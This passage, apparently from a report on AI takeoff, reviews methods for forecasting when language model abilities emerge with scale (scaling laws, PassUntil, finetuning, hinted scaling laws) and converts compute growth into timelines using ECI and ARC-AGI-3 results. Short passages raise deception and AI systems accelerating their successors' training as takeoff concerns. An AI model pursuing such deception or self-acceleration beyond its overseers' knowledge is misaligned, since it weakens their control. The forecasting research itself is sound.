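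The loss is easy to forecast over such a wide range of compute partly because it changes so little. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05, ten thousand times the compute reduces the loss by 37 per cent, and with an exponent of 0.055 it reduces the loss by 40 per cent. Getting the exponent wrong by a tenth therefore shifts the forecast by less than 5 per cent. A similar error would shift the forecast much more for a test score that climbs from near zero to near perfect over the same range.

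### Forecasting the score on a chosen test

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded these predictions before training ended. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that solve it, and OpenAI found that, for a group of problems, approximately

−average of log(pass rate) = α / Cᵏ

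where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm turns a steep curve into a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose all the problems in a group are equally hard and each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side. The pass rate could then go from 2 per cent to 14, 38 and 61 per cent, while the quantity that OpenAI extrapolated kept falling at a steady rate.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Its forecast of GPT-4's performance was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one it plotted, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

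This is a real forecast over a long range, but it covers only problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in many attempts, so even the small models already had the ability slightly. The average logarithm of the pass rates also doesn't determine how many problems a model will solve. If a model has a 90 per cent pass rate on one problem and 0.1 per cent on another, the average pass rate is 45 per cent, but the average logarithm corresponds to only 3 per cent. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduces this discrepancy because pass rates within a group are more alike.

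Extrapolating from smaller models would have failed to predict GPT-4's performance on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking based on the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concludes that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat the forecast. Work with open models suggests that such forecasts hold over a shorter range of compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) extrapolates the logarithm of pass rates in a similar way. On the benchmark it examines, forecasts were useful when they drew on models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. When they drew only on models further below that, the errors grew and the fitted constants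 became unreliable.

### Wrong answers and failed formulas

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found, they also depend on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the strongest wrong option 0.01, with nearly all the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 0.06 and 0.08. The probability of the correct option has tripled, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model gets the question wrong because the wrong option is now more probable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well, and think scaling laws for them may be possible.

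Loss can even fall without any improvement in accuracy. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on MMLU mathematics. Their loss fell by 31 per cent while their accuracy stayed near 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, though the test used only 250 questions.

Lourie, Hu and Cho stated the general problem in the title of a 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Downstream tasks test particular abilities rather than text prediction. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper in arguing that no single type of formula fits every task. Some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off, and some get worse.

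Hu, Pan and colleagues therefore replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network forecasts the test scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in the first fifth of training and the probabilities that the new model assigns to 256,000 individual pieces of text.

Over 66 tests, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points. The standard method, an S-shaped curve relating loss to score, was off by an average of 3.56 points, even though it used the true future loss. The network also predicted better from the individual probabilities than from their average, which suggests that the average loss leaves out information about abilities.

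These errors are small partly because the scores did not vary much. On MMLU, guessing the average score of the models in the training data would give an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the standard curve and 2.0 for the network. The forecasts are also short-range. Compute grows in proportion to the amount of text during a run, so someone who has seen the first fifth of a run is forecasting at most a fivefold increase in compute.

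### Measuring success rates close to zero

It is hard to predict an ability by fitting a curve to small models' scores if those scores are all zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) addressed this with a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts each question until it succeeds. If *r* successes take *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. With up to 100,000 attempts per question, the method could detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

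From the scaling law for loss, they derived a formula for the success rate:

success rate = exp(−c / Nᵅ)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. They fitted it to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They did this for two series of models, trained on different mixtures of text, and fitted each question separately to allow for differences in difficulty.

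| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 4.40% | +3% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.311% | +19% |

The paper's abstract highlights the smallest of the four errors, 0.05 per cent. The largest error is on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that researchers often cite as an example of emergence. A simpler fit to each test's average score did better on that task, forecasting 9 per cent too low, but its errors on the other three ranged from 9 to 21 per cent.

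The forecasts also covered only a small increase in compute. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the 2.4-billion-parameter model took about 2.6 times as much compute as the next-largest. The more important result is that models that seem to score zero can have success rates that rise steadily with size. PassUntil can measure this rise only on tests where guessing almost never works, which rules out multiple choice.

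### When improvement accelerates

Some of the measured success rates did not follow the formula. Hu, Liu and colleagues tried eight BIG-bench tasks that require a model to learn deliberately unnatural patterns from examples in its prompt. On five, the success rate rose faster and faster relative to the formula as the models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, at least one of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so they could not determine the shape of the curve.

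Having to get several steps right doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that if success at each step follows the formula, forecasts from small models overestimate how well large models will do at the whole task. The easy steps account for much of the early improvement, and the hardest step eventually limits further progress. Barak's argument about long chains of reasoning is still a reason to expect steep curves.

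They suggest instead that a model may contain more than one method for a task. Suppose an old method starts out poor and improves slowly, while a new one starts much worse but improves faster. The table applies their formula to each method, with c = 8 and α = 0.2 for the old one and c = 20 and α = 0.7 for the new one.

| Model size, relative to the smallest | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
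| 1 | 0.03% | Almost 0% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4% | 45% |

If models always use whichever method works better at their size, a forecaster who has seen sizes up to 5 will have measured only the old method. Extrapolating from those results to size 100 gives 4 per cent, but the true score will be 45 per cent. More attempts per question would not help, because the small models' success rates contain almost no information about the method that larger models use.

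The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers used only 20 questions per task, and their two-method curve has twice as many adjustable numbers as the standard formula, so it should fit better anyway. They fitted the accelerating curves after the fact, and they describe their test of the explanation as superficial. But even if the explanation is wrong, the acceleration makes prediction harder, because a success rate can rise smoothly and still depart from any curve fitted to its early part.

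### Forecasting where a score leaves chance

Chance-level scores on a multiple-choice test give a forecaster even less information. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, obtained an earlier signal by finetuning small models, that is, training them further on examples of the task. A finetuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than an ordinary model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Finetuning on more examples moves that point to even smaller models.

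Snell and colleagues describe the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

Here L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score at chance, A is the slope of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then let E depend on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k(log D)ᵅ + C

where k, α and C are constants to be fitted. After finetuning small models on different amounts of data, they extrapolate this second curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is a forecast of the loss at which models will begin to do the task without finetuning.

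Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model scored at or near chance on all four tests throughout training, while the two larger models rose above chance before their training ended. Using only saved copies of the smallest model, the researchers predicted the loss at which this rise began, with an error of at most 0.1 on every test.

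They then discarded the later copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. For MMLU, they could forecast the rise using only models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model that beat chance. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K's math problems, 2.3 for CoLA (which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical), and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The results were somewhat erratic, and one GSM8K forecast failed even though one from less compute had succeeded.

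An allowance of 0.1 in the loss is generous. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, lowering the loss from 2.10 to 2.00 takes about four to six times as much compute, depending on whether the irreducible loss is taken to be 1.61 or 1.69. The comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA's losses come from different text, but a forecast could count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, were about as large as the distance being forecast. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

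Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a harder test, a collection of programming problems called APPS. Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. They predicted that a model of the same family would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model is that large, so they could not check the prediction.

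Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their fourfold lead is far shorter than OpenAI's thousandfold lead on HumanEval. But OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems occasionally, while Snell and colleagues began with models that performed at chance. They don't know why finetuning makes the rise come earlier. It may speed up a change that would have happened later with scale, or it may only bring out an ability the model already has. They expect the method to work less well for agents, which may have to combine many skills.

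Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's observational scaling laws use more data and require no finetuning. They relate a test score to general capability, so a forecaster can combine data from many model families and learn from models already past the steep part of the curve. But no such models exist yet when someone is forecasting the first model to have an ability.

### Giving small models part of the answer

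A forecast over a much longer range comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They make a test easier by giving the model help, which lifts small models above zero, and then measure how accuracy depends on both help and scale. They tried three kinds of help:

- **Truncation** puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt.
- **Masking** shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
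- **Logit mixing** combines the model's preferences for each next token with those of a stronger "teacher" model.

For the first two, the hint level H runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (the full solution, usually without the final answer). For logit mixing, H is the weight on the teacher model's logits and can exceed 1. H = 0 is always the original test, so the researchers can fit a curve to scores on the easier versions and forecast the score without help.

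Suppose a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP needs a hint level of 0.9 to get half the questions right, and one trained with 10²¹ FLOP needs 0.6. Ten times the compute lowers the required hint level by 0.3. If that trend holds, a model trained with 10²² FLOP will need a hint level of 0.3, and one trained with 10²³ FLOP will get half the questions right without hints. A forecaster can work this out even if both existing models score zero on the original test.

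Van Adrichem and colleagues turn this idea into a single formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

where C is the base-10 logarithm of compute (or of the number of parameters) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constants L and A set the curve's lower and upper limits, and F is a floor that keeps the accuracy flat before the rise begins. The exchange rate between help and scale is β₁/β₂. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 5, ten times the compute is worth 0.3 units of help.

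The main test used Delphi, a family of open models trained at twelve levels of compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, the models solved 0.5 to 2 per cent of GSM8K problems without help. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7 per cent.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9 per cent without help. With logit mixing, the hinted curve predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. Forecasts from nine sets of smaller models were off by 3.3 points on average. The largest error was 6.6 points, in a forecast from 0.03 per cent of the largest model's compute, and the forecasts stabilised once they used models trained with up to about 0.2 per cent of that compute.

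### Why the ordinary forecast fails in both directions

A standard curve fitted to the same Delphi models without hints, using those up to 10²⁰ FLOP, gave a forecast 13 points too low. Including models up to 10²² FLOP still left it 12 points too low. The standard curve in the paper's opening figure overshoots instead, apparently because it comes from a different fit. For that figure, the researchers used only the three smallest models, which had at most roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of compute, about 5,600 times less than the largest model.

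A forecast from an ordinary curve can be too high or too low because scores near zero barely determine the curve's slope. For example, a forecaster might draw an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent through only two scores, one of them a score of 1 per cent from a model trained with 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Score at 10²⁰ FLOP | Forecast at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 5% |
| 2.0% | 14% |
| 2.5% | 30% |

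If the score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 per cent, the forecast rises from 5 to 30 per cent. Such a small difference could come from the random seed or from lucky guesses, since Snell and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer scores 2.6 per cent on GSM8K. In the most extreme case van Adrichem and colleagues report, a standard curve fitted to two Qwen2.5 models predicted that the family's largest model would score almost 100 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. It scored 12 per cent, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

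Across Delphi and four families of finished models, hints reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The main comparisons used the average of the forecasts from masking and truncation, which beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 cases.

The average did well on Delphi partly because two errors cancelled out. In forecasts beyond ten times the compute, masking gave results that were much too low and truncation gave results that were much too high. These errors might not cancel on another test. Logit mixing worked better on Delphi because the researchers had a strong outside teacher that used the same tokens. For the other families, they tried teachers from within each family, which produced poor forecasts.

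### What hints can't supply

The accuracy of the Delphi forecasts also depended on having several training runs at most levels of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra models with new seeds and averaged the results. With only the original run at each level, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that small transformers of the same size often differed greatly in ability. Developers can repeat small runs cheaply, but they can't use the average to predict whether a single large run will do better or worse than expected.

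The kind of hint also matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried giving the correct answer with probability H and otherwise letting the model answer. Two models that score zero without help will both score H with it, so their scores can't be used to tell which is closer to success. A good hint leaves part of the work to the model, so more capable models can make better use of it.

They also compared hints with a two-stage forecast that resembles the observational approach. It first estimates how well a larger model will predict the text of the correct solutions, then converts that estimate into accuracy. With small Delphi models alone, the error was 16 to 24 points, because the second stage was again fitted only to scores near zero. Adding eleven stronger models from other families fixed the second stage, but small errors in the first stage still led to large errors in accuracy.

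Hints work only if someone has chosen a test and has either a correct solution to each problem or a teacher that can solve them. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had leading AI models write the solutions. They kept only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they needed a verified solution to each. The forecasts on these two tests therefore concern abilities that stronger models already had. To forecast an ability that no model has, people would have to write the solutions, and they could not provide hints for a problem that nobody can solve.

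All the target models already existed, too. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their formula after seeing scores across whole families, including the largest models, although they fitted its constants only to the smaller ones. Their main results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero. Someone making a real forecast would not know which cases to leave out, and would need to know how often the method predicts a rise that never comes. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast was a stricter test in that the company recorded it before training ended.

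### When the relation between compute and score changes

A forecast based on compute can also go out of date as developers find better ways to train their models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using results from about 7,000 models. For each of six tests, they estimated the best performance developers had typically reached with a given amount of compute for the main stage of training. They did this by fitting an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models should not exceed.

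They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against those from the next, using four periods up to March 2025. On four of the six tests, which covered expert knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Since only 2 per cent of models were meant to beat the boundary, an error of two points could mean that twice as many did. Over all six tests, the S-shaped boundary had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that did not depend on compute.

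On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that had completed only the main stage of training scored well below the boundary in mathematics, but close to it on a test of knowledge. Later training therefore seems to matter much more for mathematics than for knowledge, and improving it can raise scores without increasing the compute that the forecast is based on. A forecaster who relied on the old boundary would have overestimated the compute needed to reach a given level of mathematical ability.

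The check covered only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the boundaries extend to larger models. It tests whether a curve remains valid over time, while the Delphi experiment tests whether a curve extends to greater scale when the training method is fixed. A forecast of a developer's next model would need a curve that holds both over time and at greater scale.

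### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

All of these methods require someone to pick a test first. For example, nobody could have plotted a curve for GPT-3's chain-of-thought reasoning beforehand, even with better formulas, because nobody was measuring it.

However, many of the abilities that worry people have already been identified. Snell and colleagues list planning, deception and writing malicious software among them. For these, building a test that weak models can attempt and someone can grade is harder than imagining the ability. Cost is one obstacle. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by a leading model at one government test of hacking skills costs between $3,000 and $5,000, which would make thousands of attempts per task too expensive. They suggest giving the model a hint by starting it partway through a successful attempt, but they have not tried this.

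Repeated sampling has one advantage over hints for tasks that nobody can yet do, because it requires only a way to check an answer. For instance, a program can verify a mathematical proof that no person has found, or confirm that an attack on a test computer worked. But the models must succeed occasionally before there is anything to extrapolate, and accelerated emergence could still make the extrapolation too low.

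Abilities that depend on an unexpected combination of skills are even harder to predict. A developer might forecast scores for programming, planning and persuasion quite accurately without considering what a model could do with all three together. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that registering forecasts before large training runs would become common. Such a record would show how often forecasters are wrong about the abilities they list, but it would not cover abilities that nobody thought to list.

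## From a jump in scale to a jump in time

Even an accurate forecast of the scale at which an ability will appear doesn't give a date. A steep curve on a graph of finished models means an abrupt change in the world only if developers cross the steep part quickly, the change covers enough abilities to matter, and people use the resulting model widely.

### Converting compute into time

The research institute Epoch AI tracks how fast developers add compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Suppose an ability goes from nearly absent to reliable while compute grows by a factor W, the width of the transition. If compute grows by a factor g each year, the transition takes

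time in years = ln W / ln g

A tenfold transition therefore takes ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for the growth rate, fourfold to sixfold a year, puts the time between 15 and 20 months.

Better training methods shorten the transition because they let a developer get the same result from less compute. If they triple the effectiveness of each unit of compute every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the tenfold transition takes about 10 months. The last column of the table is based on methods improving tenfold a year instead.

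| Width of the transition | Compute alone (5× a year) | With threefold better methods (15×) | With tenfold better methods (50×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10× | 17 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 100× | 34 months | 20 months | 14 months |

Compute alone grows fivefold a year, or about 14 per cent a month, so a transition would have to fit within a 14 per cent increase in compute to take only a month. The closest pair of models in Wei and colleagues' early cases differed in compute by a factor of two, so those curves cannot show whether any transition was that narrow.

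The growth rate of training compute may also change. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a transition spanning a tenfold increase in compute would take 22 months. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

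Growth could instead speed up if AI systems improved the methods used to train their successors. For a tenfold transition to take one month, effective compute would have to grow tenfold every month. That is far faster than the current trend, but people did most of the research during the period the trend covers. Even if ability rises smoothly with scale, takeoff could be fast if more capable systems make scale grow faster.

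### How the gap between releases changes what people see

Outsiders see this growth only when a developer releases a model. Suppose a score follows an S-shaped curve that rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a tenfold increase in compute. The table gives the scores of four successive models, placed evenly around the middle of the curve, for three sizes of compute gap between models.

| Compute between releases | Time between releases at 5× a year | Time at 15× a year | Scores of four successive models |
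|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8 months | 5 months | 4%, 26%, 74%, 96% |
| 10× | 17 months | 10 months | 0.1%, 10%, 90%, 99.9% |
| 30× | 25 months | 15 months | 0%, 4%, 96%, 100% |

The ability develops in the same way in every row. With a threefold gap between releases, people see a weak version and then a fairly good one before the ability becomes reliable. With a thirtyfold gap, one release almost always fails and the next almost always succeeds, though a model could still happen to land in the middle of the curve and score 50 per cent.

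A wider gap makes the surprise larger, but it also takes longer to cross if compute stays on its trend. In the last row, two years pass between releases, though the public learns little about the ability during that time. A developer can jump ahead of the trend only if it already has the chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Outsiders could therefore notice preparations for an unusually large run, even if they couldn't foresee what the model would do.

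Gaps in scale between successive models are now much narrower than the hundredfold step in parameters from GPT-2 to GPT-3, at least across the industry. In data Epoch AI collected up to September 2026, thirteen models set new records for general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, about one every 53 days. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases by only 26 per cent in 53 days. The records come from several developers with different methods, so they don't form a clean scaling curve, but they make it less likely that the world will go straight from a model without some ability to one that has mastered it merely because nobody released a model of intermediate size.

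### What a transition within a run can show

A transition within a single run can be far quicker. Induction heads formed in a window that would be less than 1 per cent of a run as long as GPT-3's. In a three-month run, 1 per cent is about 22 hours, and in a nine-month run it is less than three days. Transitions within a run are the only abrupt changes in the evidence so far that happen on the timescale of the fastest imagined takeoffs.

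An abrupt transition during training rarely produces a jump between released models. If every model forms induction heads early in training, users never see a model without them. People outside the company see the transition only if one model stops training just before it and the next continues past it. If an ability appeared abruptly at 10²⁶ FLOP, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would lack it and one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have it.

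The known cases, such as grokking and the formation of induction heads, also involve narrow skills. Such a transition would be direct evidence about takeoff only if it produced a wide range of important abilities at once, or a single decisive one.

They do matter for the people who train the models. A developer that tests its model once a month could find a dangerous ability that was absent at the previous test, and its staff may use a model long before the public does. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw its first convincing results on training reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, so what looked like a sudden advance to outsiders had been under way inside the company for over a year.

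### What a jump between generations can show

A jump between model generations is closer to what the takeoff debate is about, because it changes what people can do with AI, but its causes are harder to separate. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and alignment together. We therefore can't tell from the jump over the previous model what an increase in scale alone would have done.

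OpenAI has since published data that separate one of these causes from the rest. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the company's models' loss on held-out internal code after pretraining. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki associates each level with new abilities, from fluent conversation to advanced mathematics and cybersecurity, and says nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

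The conversion from scale to time can vary widely. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further abilities, which he can't name, between 0.68 and 0.70. The fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Models would therefore reach a given loss threshold much sooner, even if the ability improved no more sharply as loss fell than it did before.

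Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that this first stage of training still brings gains. The sevenfold figure is less certain, since the second line covers less than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He also notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord, he reports, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

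Mowshowitz also points out that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The models still became far more capable, mostly because of training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in writing makes a model more capable without lowering its loss. Abilities can therefore advance quickly while loss hardly changes, and a fall in loss may have little to do with a jump that follows it.

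Steady improvement could also explain the mathematical results. An open problem is an extreme all-or-nothing test, so models could improve for years without solving any and then solve several in quick succession. By November 2026, OpenAI had been posing such problems to its models for more than a year, and it says the major results began when it moved to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Its account is good evidence that the useful results came suddenly, but weaker evidence that the models' mathematical ability improved suddenly.

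### Whether many abilities jump together

A large discontinuity in AI capability would require many abilities to jump at about the same time, or a jump in one ability so important that the others hardly mattered. The first possibility is easier to check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score per model. As Globaia explains, it estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that have taken several tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index.

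Since September 2024, the best score has risen almost linearly, by 14 points a year. Models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year. The table gives the largest steps between successive record holders up to June 2026.

| Previous record | New record | Date of new record | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | o1-mini (136.6) | September 2024 | 6.6 |
| o1-mini (136.6) | o1 (142.7) | December 2024 | 6.0 |
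| GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | April 2026 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | November 2025 | 2.8 |

The two largest steps both came with the first reasoning models, which were trained with a new method. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning was at about 134.3 when OpenAI released o1, and at its rate of growth would have reached o1's score about 16 months later. This is the closest the record comes to a discontinuity. The gain came in two releases three months apart, and progress then continued from the higher level at more than twice the old rate.

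The index shows nothing comparable in 2026, even though the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the record rose from 155.1 to 162.5, a rate of 15 points a year. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The trend line for early September was at 165.3. Lee used a different edition of the index, so the comparison is accurate only to about a point, but Astra was clearly not far above the trend.

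Astra's abilities also advanced unevenly. It scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A new generation can therefore be a clear advance in one field and trail a competitor in another, even when both involve long chains of exact reasoning.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

A single test can behave very differently from the index. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal efficiently. People can solve all the games, but the best AI model at the launch in March 2026 scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, and called the result a "noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of leading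 models.

The rise was extremely fast, but it took more than one step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8 per cent under the standard conditions, and Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent when ARC Prize tested it later that month. Compute on its usual trend would only have doubled in those five months or so. If compute alone had caused the rise, the transition on this test would have been exceptionally narrow. But the models came from two companies and differed in their training, so we can't tell from the scores how narrow the transition is for any one method.

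Test conditions matter almost as much as the model. The standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, carries forward only the notes the model saves. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this second harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this figure with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the second harness, 34 points more than its best result on the standard one.

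A harness can also raise a score without making a model more capable in general. The Decoder describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness people had built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar one. Astra's second harness was not specific to any game, so its result is more impressive, but it still suggests that the ability to keep track of a long game may have improved more gradually than scores on the standard harness imply. Testing the March models with comparable memory would help show whether it did.

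ARC Prize found a "binary-like pattern" in which a model that has understood the rules of a game generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to solve games only after far more exploration than people need. Success on each level may therefore be abrupt, while the total score depends on how many levels a model understands. ARC Prize warns that the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

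Between March and September, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 62 percentage points while the ECI stayed roughly on its trend. The two results are compatible if Astra made an unusually large gain on this kind of task and an ordinary one on most others.

### Whether the average hides the jumps that matter

One objection is that a combined index was bound to look smooth. If an index averaged 40 tests and a model gained 60 points on one of them, the index would rise by only 1.5 points. Dozens of such jumps at different times could produce a steady line, much as separately learned skills can add up to a smooth loss curve.

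By the same arithmetic, a jump on most tests at once would show up in the average. If the model gained 60 points on 30 of the 40 tests at once, the index would rise by 45 points. A smooth index is therefore compatible with many separate jumps, but it is evidence against a broad one. The ECI is not a simple average, but a gain on most tests at once should raise it too, and the o1 models show that it can reflect a marked change within a few months.

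This reply works only for abilities that the tests cover. An index of school subjects, programming and puzzles might barely rise when a model became able to run an AI laboratory by itself. The decisive ability could also depend on one last skill that the model had not needed for other tests.

The index has also become less precise at the top. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, a width of 2.8 points. For Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, it runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.4 points, or more than five months of progress at the current rate. Tests that leading models have nearly mastered no longer separate them well, so a moderate jump could go unnoticed until harder tests are available. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that gives better-justified estimates of this uncertainty, but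 no statistical method can recover differences that the tests don't measure.

### From one model to the world

Even a broad jump in one model's abilities would not immediately produce an equal jump in AI's influence on the world. A company can install a new model on all its servers within days, but it has a limited number of servers. A researcher at Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute for research, training and running its models. The leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. A jump confined to OpenAI would at first reach only OpenAI's share, and building more data centres takes years.

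Rivals also tend to be close behind. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and reported a loss of 0.819. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft as calling this similar to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another widely used index in November 2026. With competitors this close, a sudden advance may put a developer only a few months ahead.

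These limits matter less for abilities that need little compute to do great harm or speed up research. A model would not need a large share of the world's chips to find security flaws in widely used software or to discover a much more efficient way to train its successor. A more efficient training method would also raise the growth rate used to convert scale into time, so every later transition would take less time than the current trend implies.

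## How both sides of the takeoff debate used the findings, 2022 to 2024

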